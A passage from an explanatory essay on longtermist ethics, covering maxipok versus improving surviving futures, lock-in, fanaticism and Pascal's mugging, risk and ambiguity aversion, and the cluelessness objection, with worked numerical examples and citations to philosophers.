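Uncertainty also weakens the case for ignoring trajectory impact. If there is a 20% chance that Dichotomy is false, the expected benefit of improving a surviving future falls to about a fifth, not to zero. One could give Dichotomy extra weight because the best futures would be so much better if it were true. But the same reasoning gives even more weight to the hypothesis that the best uses are 100,000 times better than the rest, and more still to a ratio of ten billion, with no obvious place to stop.

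None of this refutes maxipok as a rule of thumb, which is how Bostrom presented it, because such a rule can have many exceptions and still be better than the alternatives. Maxipok may hold up well enough if most lasting changes for the worse would destroy over 90% of the future's value, since those already count as existential catastrophes. It is also easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all agree not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on whose values should shape it.

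MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They don't show that following this advice would usually lead to better choices than following maxipok. But they make a strong case against following maxipok when there is good evidence that a safer future would also be a worse one.

### Would smaller improvements last?

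Someone could reject Dichotomy and still defend maxipok by arguing that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects, while the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would support a different rule, maximising the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives. Work to stop AI from taking over would then matter much less, because even AIs that killed everyone would probably continue a civilisation of their own.

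They also doubt that everything else fades. They think that lock-in, their term for civilisation entering a persistent state, is at least as likely this century as extinction. They describe two main ways it could happen:

- Someone could give artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, the task of enforcing a constitution. Such a system could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check that its goals had not changed.
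- Groups could divide up the stars and keep what they first claimed. Interstellar distances may make a star system easy to defend even against a much stronger attacker.

Smaller events could affect what gets locked in. A dictator who takes power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, then develop AGI and stay in power permanently. People could try to improve what gets locked in, for example by spreading control over AGI among several countries. They could also try to delay lock-in by temporarily banning claims on resources in space or by making major treaties expire unless governments renew them.

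In Tremlett's March 2025 symposium, Mogensen objected that extinction is permanent, while the effects of efforts to change values and institutions could easily fade unless lock-in happens soon. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much, and neither of them had much evidence.

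David Manheim (2025) argues in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that people know the main sources of existential risk and have some idea of how to reduce them, but there is no single thing they can change to determine how good the future will be, and most attempts to improve it might help in some futures and do harm in others. The philanthropic adviser Tyler John replied that people could predictably affect the very long run by building powerful, effectively immortal AI agents with well-understood goals. Manheim answered that this is the problem of AI alignment, which most people would regard as much closer to preventing existential risk.

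But the value of survival is also astronomical only if existential risk falls and stays low. Many things that could keep it low, such as a permanent world government, would themselves be lock-ins. It is therefore hard to be confident both that humanity will become permanently safe and that nothing else about civilisation will be permanent.

### How much room is there for improvement?

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays, makes the positive case for improving futures in which humanity survives. It uses a simple model:

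expected value of the future ≈ S × F

Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* suggests that the probability of avoiding a nearly worthless future (S) is above 80%, and that the expected value of the future if people do avoid one (F) is below 10% of the best that is feasible. If S were exactly 80% and F exactly 10%, eliminating the risk of a nearly worthless future would gain 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

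| S | F | Gain from removing all the risk | Gain from perfecting surviving futures | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

These ratios depend on what the best feasible future is like. F can be very low even in a happy world if value keeps growing in proportion to resources, because a civilisation that stays in the solar system uses only one of about 10^22 star systems. In the symposium, MacAskill said that perhaps the most serious problem for classical utilitarianism is its implication that a tiny chance of an ideal society across all those stars could be better than a guaranteed utopia around one of them. Someone who rejects that conclusion should probably think that F is much higher than 10%.

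The disagreement with maxipok is partly about definitions. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) counts a future as nearly worthless only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Suppose a dictatorship reduces the expected value of the future from 10% of the best feasible to 1%. Humanity still "survives" in this sense, so the model treats the loss as a fall in F. On Greaves's definition, a permanent loss of 90% of the future's expected value is an existential catastrophe, and someone following maxipok would already be trying to prevent it.

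The same essay gives a reason to think that preventing catastrophe is worth less than it seems. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the future they save is worth only 0.05 × 19% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.9%. Cutting the risk would then be worth about a fifth of the value calculated from the averages.

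Forethought also argues that people will neglect improving the future more than ensuring survival, because they don't want to die. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills all of them by 0.1 percentage points. Agencies use that figure for much smaller trade-offs, so the total may not mean much. Still, people clearly want to stay alive more than they want good laws about other galaxies.

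It is much less clear that money can improve a surviving future. A single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules about space or the rights of digital minds would probably need international agreement. Such work might also take years to have any effect, and superintelligence could arrive first. MacAskill points out that work on AI takeover once looked just as hopeless, and that he was wrong to be so sceptical. He claims only that improving surviving futures is about as important as preventing catastrophe.

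In their AI estimate, Greaves and MacAskill assume that spending $1 billion reduces existential risk by 10^-5. If S is 80% and F is 10%, spending the same amount on improving surviving futures would do about as much good by raising F to 10.000125%. Nobody could tell whether a project had achieved an increase this small, even though it sounds easy.

The two kinds of work overlap a lot. The symposium was part of the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, which asked whether extra effort should go to preventing extinction or to improving futures in which we survive. The debate defined extinction as the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, so most work on AI safety counted as "improving". jackva objected in *jackva's quick takes* that few projects predictably serve only one aim. Asteroid detection is an exception because it mainly helps humanity survive, as are laws to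 protect digital minds, which mainly affect how good the future is. But wiser decisions about powerful AI would probably help with both, so the choice matters less for the largest area of work than the ratios in the table suggest.

### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, ask how far the standard argument reaches even if it is sound. They think it directly supports only minimal longtermism, the view that philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should, for the sake of the far future, direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. Expansive longtermism adds three claims:

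- There are many very different ways to improve the far future greatly.
- Effects on the far future largely determine which option is best in nearly all decisions.
- This will remain true for decades, even if people spend over half of world GDP on the far future.

One can accept some of these claims without the others. MacAskill and Assadi defend something like the first, while Greaves and Tarsney are cautious about it. Greaves and Tarsney think that investing money for future altruists could plausibly do a lot of good, as could speeding up space settlement, since the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year. Faster economic growth on Earth seems less promising to them because it may only bring people to the same plateau sooner. They are very unsure about trying to improve values and institutions permanently. Huge numbers of people have been attempting this in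 competing directions for thousands of years, and there is no clear way to make the results last. AI-enforced institutions might make them last, but people would probably compete fiercely over what those institutions enforce.

The second claim seems implausible for everyday choices. A transport minister can't give the transport budget to AI safety researchers, and someone choosing breakfast has no option that directly reduces existential risk. However, a nutritious breakfast might make someone slightly more productive, which would slightly affect economic growth and, through it, probably the far future. If the stakes are large enough, even this effect could outweigh how the breakfast tastes. Greaves and Tarsney find the argument suggestive but inconclusive, because nobody knows how quickly such indirect effects shrink.

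In their calculation, the best share of resources for existential risk depends heavily on the size of the benefits. Suppose the world spends 0.001% of its GDP on existential risk, and each extra dollar does 10 times as much good as giving it to someone who lives on $500 a year. If returns are logarithmic, the value of an extra dollar halves each time spending doubles, so the advantage disappears when spending reaches 0.01% of GDP. Giving everyone $500 a year would take about 4% of GDP, or 400 times as much. The best division of world GDP therefore has the same 400 to 1 ratio between people's incomes and existential risk, which gets about 0.25%. If an extra dollar initially does 10,000 times as much good, the ratio becomes 2.5 to 1 in favour of existential risk, which gets about 71% of GDP and leaves everyone about $3,570 a year to live on.

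Greaves and MacAskill estimated that AI work would be 4,000 times as good as bednets, assuming 10^14 future lives. If the risk stays at 20% a century, it would be only twice as good. If bednets did about as much good per dollar as those cash transfers, the first figure would imply spending about half of world GDP on existential risk, and the second only about 0.05%.

Spending half of world GDP this way might not make life bleak. Greaves and Tarsney describe one world in which most people work on AI safety, asteroids or counterterrorism and live on rice and beans, with little healthcare or entertainment. In another, the returns to specialised work fall quickly, and the best remaining ways to reduce risk are good government, education and prosperity. They think the bleak world is somewhat less likely to be the best option, because people would burn out or rebel long before their work did much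 for the far future.

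## Should tiny probabilities of enormous value decide what to do?

Suppose you can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But if you take it, the thousand people will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. Greaves and MacAskill find it intuitive that you may save the thousand, and they regard cases like this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. They estimate that $100 spent on reducing risk from AI lowers existential risk by one in a trillion, so the odds in the example are not far-fetched.

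Fanaticism is the view that an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large good is better than any certain modest good. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks that value has no upper limit must accept it. A probability p of winning a prize worth more than x/p has a higher expected value than a certain good worth x, however small p is. On the total view, a larger prize is always possible, because there could always be more happy people.

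### Pascal's mugging

The best-known example is Pascal's mugging, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Bostrom later turned into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer, eventually to 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. If Pascal thinks there is even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days in expectation, so he hands over the wallet, and anyone else could rob him the same way.

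Pascal could reply that larger promises are less believable. If his confidence falls as fast as the promised reward grows, the expected value never gets large. This is probably right about muggers, but a fanatic needs it to hold for every far-fetched hypothesis. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a general penalty: the more people a claim implies you could affect, the less likely you are to be in such an unusual position. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone who applied this penalty would have to reject such claims even given overwhelming evidence. The penalty would also remove much of the case for preventing extinction, which assumes that a few billion people alive now can affect 10^14 or more later ones.

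The evidence for the danger from asteroids or pandemics is much better than the evidence in Pascal's mugging, where Pascal has only a stranger's word. But the calculation has the same form, since it also multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous value.

### Why is fanaticism hard to avoid?

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that one for a ticket that gives 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability of getting them by only 0.1%.

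| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 10^5,000 | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every swap looks like an excellent deal, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. The same reasoning applies to lives saved and to steps smaller than 0.1%.

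So anyone who rejects fanaticism has to deny transitivity or refuse some swap. Refusing a swap means holding that, at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny fall in its probability, a view Beckstead and Thomas call timidity.

Timidity has stranger results than refusing one of the devil's offers, which may sound like ordinary prudence. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone changes it to give a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. The next change gives a 9.9% chance of saving 100,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 998. After a thousand such changes, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving nobody. Each change looks like a large improvement, yet a timid theory can imply that the final raffle is no better than the original.

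### Could people ignore tiny probabilities?

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Nicolaus Bernoulli made a similar suggestion in 1714. This rule easily handles muggers and the one-in-a-trillion gamble.

The trouble with ignoring tiny probabilities is that people can divide any risk into parts small enough to ignore. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction this century is about 1 in 37 million for each day. If the threshold is one in a million, someone who considers each day separately would ignore the whole risk, but someone who considers the century as a whole would not. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that theories of this kind can't avoid depending on how one divides up the possibilities.

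Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version called tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small amount of probability at each end, except to break ties. This no longer depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. But a chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives is then no better than a chance just above it of creating one life. And if the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize still beats any certain good, which is hardly less fanatical. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads to either fanatical verdicts or circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help.

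Monton also argues that maximising expected value gives better results only in the long run, and that people don't live long enough to face the same long shot many times. Wilkinson replies in *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if they all maximise expected value, some of their long shots will eventually succeed. This reply is good when the long shots are independent, but much weaker for existential risk, where all the donors' long shots depend on the same outcome.

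### Could value have an upper limit?

If value has a ceiling, no prize is large enough to make up for a sufficiently tiny probability. Someone who thinks goodness has no limit can get the same result from extreme risk aversion, by maximising a utility that levels off as the amount of good rises.

Suppose that saving n lives has a utility of n/(n + 10^12). Utility then rises almost in proportion to n at first but never reaches 1, which is about a trillion times the utility of saving one life. Saving a thousand people for certain has a utility of about 10^-9, while a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion has an expected utility of about 10^-12, so the safe option now has about a thousand times the expected utility.

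The ceiling does less damage to the case for prioritizing existential risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 10^14 future lives, which has an expected utility of about 10^-5. Spending the same money on bednets would save 250,000 people, which has a utility of 2.5 × 10^-7. AI safety spending is still 40 times as good as bednets, down from 4,000 times without the ceiling. It is worse than bednets only if the ceiling is worth less than about 25 billion lives.

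A more serious problem, as in Beckstead's asteroid story, is that the value of helping people here comes to depend on what happens elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has a similar problem. In some cases, a timid theory implies that creating some number of lives is no better than creating a trillionth as many with a trillionth of the probability, merely because of what might exist in a galaxy that nobody here can affect.

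A ceiling on value can also make people absurdly cautious. Imagine two bets on a coin toss. The first gives you 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is close enough to the ceiling, the first bet is better, because the extra years of happiness are worth less than avoiding one second of misery.

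A ceiling on value doesn't rule out every strange long shot either. In another of their examples, people live in a utopia and have good evidence that its past was equally wonderful, but an unlikely conspiracy theory holds that earlier generations hid a terrible history. If the evidence is right, the world is near the ceiling and a benefit to everyone alive adds very little value. It could therefore be better to choose an action that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true, because only then is there much room for improvement.

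### Could fanaticism be correct?

Wilkinson thinks people should accept fanaticism. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria or fund research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the distant future. Funding the research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives, and he thinks it is the better choice however small that chance is.

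He distrusts the intuition against this because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These mistakes are a reason to doubt our instincts about one-in-a-trillion gambles, though they don't show that the instincts are wrong.

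One of his arguments assumes that multiplying all the values in two options by the same number should never change which option is better. Suppose that no prize makes a one-in-a-trillion chance better than saving a thousand lives for certain. If a large enough prize could make it better than saving one life for certain, multiplying everything by a thousand would reverse the ranking. If no prize could, and the long shot also loses to every smaller certain good, there must be two almost identical probabilities between one in a trillion and certainty such that an astronomical prize at the slightly lower probability is no better than a trivial prize at the slightly higher one, which is very odd. Someone who believes in a ceiling will reject the assumption about multiplying, but it is very natural on the total view.

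Wilkinson's other main argument concerns the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley. You might be so uncertain about how much good it contained that, once you add that unknown amount to both options, the long shot gives you a better chance of reaching any given total. You should then prefer the long shot. But an opponent of fanaticism knows that she would stop preferring it if archaeologists discovered the amount, whatever it was. It seems irrational to wait for research when you already know what you will conclude from it.

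However, the uncertainty in his example would have to be on the scale of 10^15 lives for the argument to cover the case of the thousand lives and the one-in-a-trillion chance. Nobody is that uncertain about the ancient Indus Valley, though people could be about the universe as a whole. The argument therefore has some force, but only in a much more speculative setting than archaeology.

Tarsney (2023) reaches a more limited conclusion in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. He argues that fully satisfying the intuitions against fanaticism requires giving up one of three very plausible principles: that preferences don't run in a circle, that a minimal principle of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse. But deriving even a weak form of fanaticism from this result takes more contentious premises.

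Fanatics have to give up plausible principles too. The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite but every possible result is finite, so the gamble is better than any result it could give. Two such gambles are equally good at the start, but once you had seen the result of one, you would always want to swap that result for the other, unresolved gamble. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics face a version of this problem even if they don't maximise expected value.

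If infinite value is possible, fanatics also have to prefer any chance of it to any finite good, because they already prefer a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize to a guaranteed good, and an infinite prize is better still. With one further plausible assumption, even the smallest increase in the chance of infinite value outweighs everything finite. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this might make little difference in practice, because a long-lasting, flourishing civilisation is probably also the best route to infinite value. But it would change people's reasons in odd ways. The main reason to give up smoking, for example, could be the chance of living until someone discovers how to give you an infinitely good life. A civilisation that could build a utopia might also spend nearly everything on looking for such discoveries instead, even if it was almost sure they were impossible.

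### Does existential risk involve such small odds?

Even someone who rejects fanaticism can support work on existential risk if the probabilities are large enough. Greaves and MacAskill compare these probabilities with the risks people reduce by wearing seat belts. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and they suppose that a seat belt cuts this risk by a third. The table also includes, for comparison, an assumed 1 in 60 million chance that one vote decides a national election.

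| Act | Chance that it makes the difference |
| --- | --- |
| Spending $1 billion on AI safety | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wearing a seat belt for 500 miles | 1 in 3 million |
| Voting in a national election | 1 in 60 million |
| Wearing a seat belt for one mile | 1 in 1.5 billion |
| Giving $10,000 to AI safety | 1 in 10 billion |
| Giving $100 to AI safety | 1 in a trillion |

(In the passage on individual donors, Greaves and MacAskill's paper has $10 billion where this table has $1 billion. Only $1 billion fits their other figures.)

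For a government or a large foundation, the odds are well within the range that people take seriously. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, similarly argues that it is hard to find a view that undermines the usual longtermist projects without also undermining seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He adds that it would be naive to put existential risk first even if the chance of preventing extinction were one in a quadrillion.

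The online essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seat belt isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for one-in-a-million odds of a very large payoff. This seems right. Wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, whereas $1 billion spent on such odds could instead save about 250,000 people from malaria. The seat belt example shows that such odds should count for something, but it doesn't show that they should outweigh that many lives.

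Wearing a seat belt is also a poor comparison for a single person's donations. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying on the road, so always wearing a seat belt has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of saving their life. A donor who gives $10,000 a year for 40 years has only a 1 in 250 million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

But each donor is one of many. If 100,000 people each give $10,000, they raise $1 billion and together reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000. If each of them ignores their own one-in-ten-billion chance of making a difference, nobody gives and the risk isn't reduced. It would be strange if a billionaire ought to fund the work but 100,000 people with the same total wealth ought not to.

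The choice of which probabilities to discount also matters. One donor's chance of making the difference is tiny, but the chance of catastrophe is much larger. If a donation lowers the risk from AI from 0.1% to very slightly less, tail discounting with a threshold of one in a million would still count that change, provided the discounting applied to how the world turns out and not to the donor's own contribution. According to an online summary, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that the case for longtermism can survive even if people should discount small probabilities.

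Discounting tiny probabilities weakens arguments more when they rely on the largest estimates of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill note that an expected 10^18 future lives could come from a one-in-a-billion credence in a settled Solar System with 10^27 lives. The chance that $1 billion both prevents a catastrophe and secures that future is then only 1 in 10^14. Someone who ignores such odds has to use a smaller estimate, such as the 10^14 lives on Earth. With that estimate, AI work is still far better than bednets, but asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness are not.

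### Does risk aversion favour preventing catastrophe?

A person can reject fanaticism without being averse to ordinary risks, and vice versa. Risk-averse people prefer a guaranteed amount of good to a gamble with the same expected amount. For example, they buy fire insurance even though it costs more than they expect to get back. Work on existential risk resembles insurance for humanity, so Greaves and MacAskill think risk aversion strengthens their case.

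This is plausible if extinction is the worst possible outcome, but a long future full of suffering would be much worse. In a 2024 paper, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued that aversion to such a future could lead consequentialists to favour hastening extinction, even when survival has positive expected value.

His argument uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk. One starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r(p) of the probability p of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is expected value. A risk-averse person might use r(p) = p^2, which gives less weight to improvements that are far from certain.

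Suppose, with invented numbers, that extinction is worth 0 and that survival leads to one of three futures:

- a 10% chance of a terrible future worth −100
- a 70% chance of a mediocre future worth 0
- a 20% chance of a wonderful future worth 100

The expected value of survival is 20 − 10 = 10. With r(p) = p^2, however, its value is

−100 + 0.9^2 × 100 + 0.2^2 × 100 = −15

which is worse than extinction. On these numbers, even a small increase in the chance of extinction is an improvement.

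The result depends on how likely terrible futures are and how bad they would be. It also requires people to be quite strongly risk-averse about the fate of the whole world, and many consequentialists will see the conclusion as a reason not to be so risk-averse. But risk aversion also gives people more reason than most to work against permanent dictatorship or the mass suffering of digital minds, and that work doesn't require anyone to die. In this example, cutting the chance of the terrible future from 10% to 9%, and raising the chance of a mediocre one to match, is worth 1 in expected value but 1.81 to the risk-averse person.

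### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

People are often averse to ambiguity as well as to risk, meaning that they prefer gambles with known probabilities. Suppose one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. Funding bednets is like betting on the first urn, because there is good evidence of how many lives bednets save. Estimates of how much $1 billion would reduce the risk from AI are closer to guesses.

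Greaves and MacAskill reply that an altruist who dislikes ambiguity should dislike it in the state of the world, not in the difference she makes. An action whose effect is ambiguous can make the overall outcome less ambiguous. Suppose you will already win $100 if a ball from the second urn is red, and someone offers you a free $100 bet on black from either urn. If you choose the second urn, and the same draw settles both bets, you are certain to win $100, even though the chances of winning each bet are unknown.

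Existential risk is very ambiguous, with published estimates from about 1% to 50%. If a programme reduced the risk by a tenth, whatever its true level, the range would become 0.9% to 45%, which is slightly narrower. So someone who dislikes ambiguity about humanity's prospects has no obvious reason to oppose the programme. Someone who wants to be confident that her own money did some good has a reason to choose bednets, but that concern is about her own role, not about how well the world goes. Greaves and MacAskill also think ambiguity aversion is irrational, though some philosophers defend it.

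## Can anyone tell whether an act makes the far future better?

Every estimate of what $1 billion does for the far future assumes that careful spending on existential risk makes a catastrophe less likely. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can know this. Every act has countless unforeseen effects, which may matter far more than the foreseen ones. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. If the problem is as serious as it seems, consequentialists have no more reason to fund AI safety than bednets, or to fund bednets than to do nothing.

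### Lenman's argument

James Lenman gave the problem its standard form in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). His argument comes to roughly this:

1. Nobody has any idea what most of the long-run effects of an act will be.
2. If consequentialism is true, those effects largely settle which act is right.
3. So if consequentialism is true, nobody has any idea which acts are right.
4. An adequate moral theory must be able to guide people's choices.
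5. So consequentialism is not an adequate moral theory.

In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, Shiller quotes the story Lenman uses to support the first premise. About a hundred years before the birth of Jesus, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit called Richard spares a pregnant woman called Angie, who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. This is less unlikely than it sounds. A hundred generations back, a person's family tree has 2^100 places, or about 10^30, far more than the number of people alive at the time. The same people must fill many of the places, so most people of Angie's time who had any descendants in the 20th century could count Hitler among them.

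Trivial acts can also change who is born. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines stopping on the way home to help an old woman across the road. This changes the timing of both people's journeys, so they delay or hurry others by a few seconds. Some of those others will conceive a child that day, and the change in timing will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, who does different things and delays different people, so the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. The actual effects therefore don't fade like ripples on a pond, contrary to what G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart thought, even if the *expected* effects do.

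Premise 4 is the easiest to reject. Suppose a doctor has two bottles that she can't tell apart, one of which would cure her patient and the other kill him. She can't use any moral theory to work out which to give him, but it still matters whether he lives. Almost any plausible moral theory faces the same problem, since it gives consequences some weight. But a consequentialist who says only this concedes that the theory is useless in practice. Most consequentialists have tried to resist step 3 instead.

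### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

The unforeseen effects of an act can add up to a large total even if each is as likely to be good as bad. Suppose an act has *n* unforeseen effects, each independent of the others and equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. The expected total is 0, but each effect has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent effects add up, so the total has a variance of *n* and a typical size of about √n. With a million such effects, the total is typically about 1,000 away from zero, even though the average effect is typically within about 0.001 of it.

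Now suppose that helping the old woman also has a foreseeable benefit worth 10.

| Unforeseen effects | Typical size of their total | Chance that helping turns out better | Expected value of helping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 82% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 54% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50.4% | 10 |

Greaves accepts that, as the third column implies, nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another. An objective consequentialist, who judges acts by their actual results, is clueless in this sense. But the expected value stays at 10 however many unforeseen effects there are, so a subjective consequentialist should still help.

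The table assumes that each unforeseen effect is as likely to be good as bad. Greaves defends this by pointing out that for every story in which helping the woman leads to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is a parallel one in which *not* helping her does, and nothing makes either more plausible.

Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, by which people give possibilities equal probability when their evidence favours none of them. Applied without limits, the principle leads to contradictions. If a book's colour is unknown, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of 1/2, while dividing them into ten colours gives it 1/10. Greaves replies that only the unrestricted principle fails. Nobody has stated the right restrictions, but people often rely on restricted versions, for instance when they assume that an unfamiliar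 coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads. Statisticians do something similar when they analyse medical trials, so a patient who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice.

Greaves seems right. Someone who was 90% sure that helping the woman would produce the dictator, while admitting they had no evidence for it, would clearly be making a mistake.

### Patterns, scepticism and chance

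Joanna Burch-Brown's 2014 reply to Lenman doesn't depend on the principle of indifference. She argued that even if nobody can predict the results of a single act, people can know what certain types of act tend to do. Vaccinating children, for example, usually has good results, whatever one vaccinated child later does. But the evidence for such patterns covers decades or at most centuries, so it supports ordinary good deeds much better than it supports any view about people living in a million years.

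Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. People can't prove that they aren't dreaming, but few conclude that there is no world outside their minds. Dorsey thinks cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles realists. This is a good answer to premise 4 because it separates what is true from what people can know, but it is less helpful to someone choosing between charities. Most people think sceptical scenarios are false, whereas acts almost certainly have huge unforeseen effects.

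Shiller argues that if the world contains genuine chance, most acts make little difference to the odds of good and bad futures. Imagine two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. Someone tosses one of them, keeps using it as long as it lands the way it usually does, and switches coins whenever it doesn't. After 100 tosses, the chance that the last toss matches the first coin's usual side is only

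(1 + 0.96^100)/2 ≈ 50.8%

The first coin hardly matters, because later chance events have as much influence as it does. Similarly, sparing Angie may have been necessary for Hitler's birth without making it more likely that someone like him would come to power in the 20th century.

The argument assumes that there is real chance in nature, which Shiller says is plausible but unproven. It also shows only that the changes in probability are small, and small changes can matter a great deal if the future is large. Shiller gives 10^-20 as an example of a shift that isn't massive. If there are 10^24 future lives and the shift is in the probability of extinction, it is worth 10,000 lives in expectation. The argument also doesn't cover acts with irreversible effects. If one result in the coin game ended the game for good, the choice of the first coin could matter a lot.

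### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves calls cases like the old woman's "simple cluelessness" and thinks they are harmless. In "complex cluelessness", people have some reason to think one act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be better, some reason to think the other's will, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is bednets. Charity evaluators count the children saved, but saving children also systematically affects population size. The saved children may have children, but parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer, and studies disagree about whether this fully offsets the lives saved. A larger population might strain the environment, or it might produce more inventors. Outside funding for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. In lecture slides, Greaves takes saving a child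 to be worth about 60 years of healthy life and thinks the side effects are almost certainly larger, though nobody knows whether they are good or bad.

The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because the arguments for overpopulation and underpopulation are not symmetrical. No plausible rule requires conflicting bodies of evidence to balance exactly.

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The boundary is certainly less sharp than it first looks. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, points out that someone who helps the old woman is more likely to become her friend, or fall in love with her son, than someone who walks past, so even the standard simple case isn't perfectly symmetrical. He suggests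 that a case is simple if there is no reason to think that one act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be substantially better than the other's.

Friederich also suggests why the two kinds of case feel so different. Flicking a switch turns on a lamp in all sorts of conditions, so he calls this causation insensitive. Helping the old woman leads to a particular child's birth only if thousands of other details are right, so this causation is sensitive. Sensitive effects are usually impossible to predict, and people can ignore them. The worrying effects, such as those of bednets on population, would occur in many different circumstances.

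Some possible side effects of an act can be studied. GiveWell looked at whether bednets make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damage local markets, cause unfairness within villages or draw skilled workers away from other jobs, and concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. Friederich adds that predictions of ecological collapse from the 1940s and 1960s have so far been wrong, while child mortality and extreme poverty have fallen. This evidence largely answers worries about the next few decades, but it does much less to answer worries about the next million years, because no field study could detect a tiny effect on the risk of extinction.

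### Imprecise probabilities

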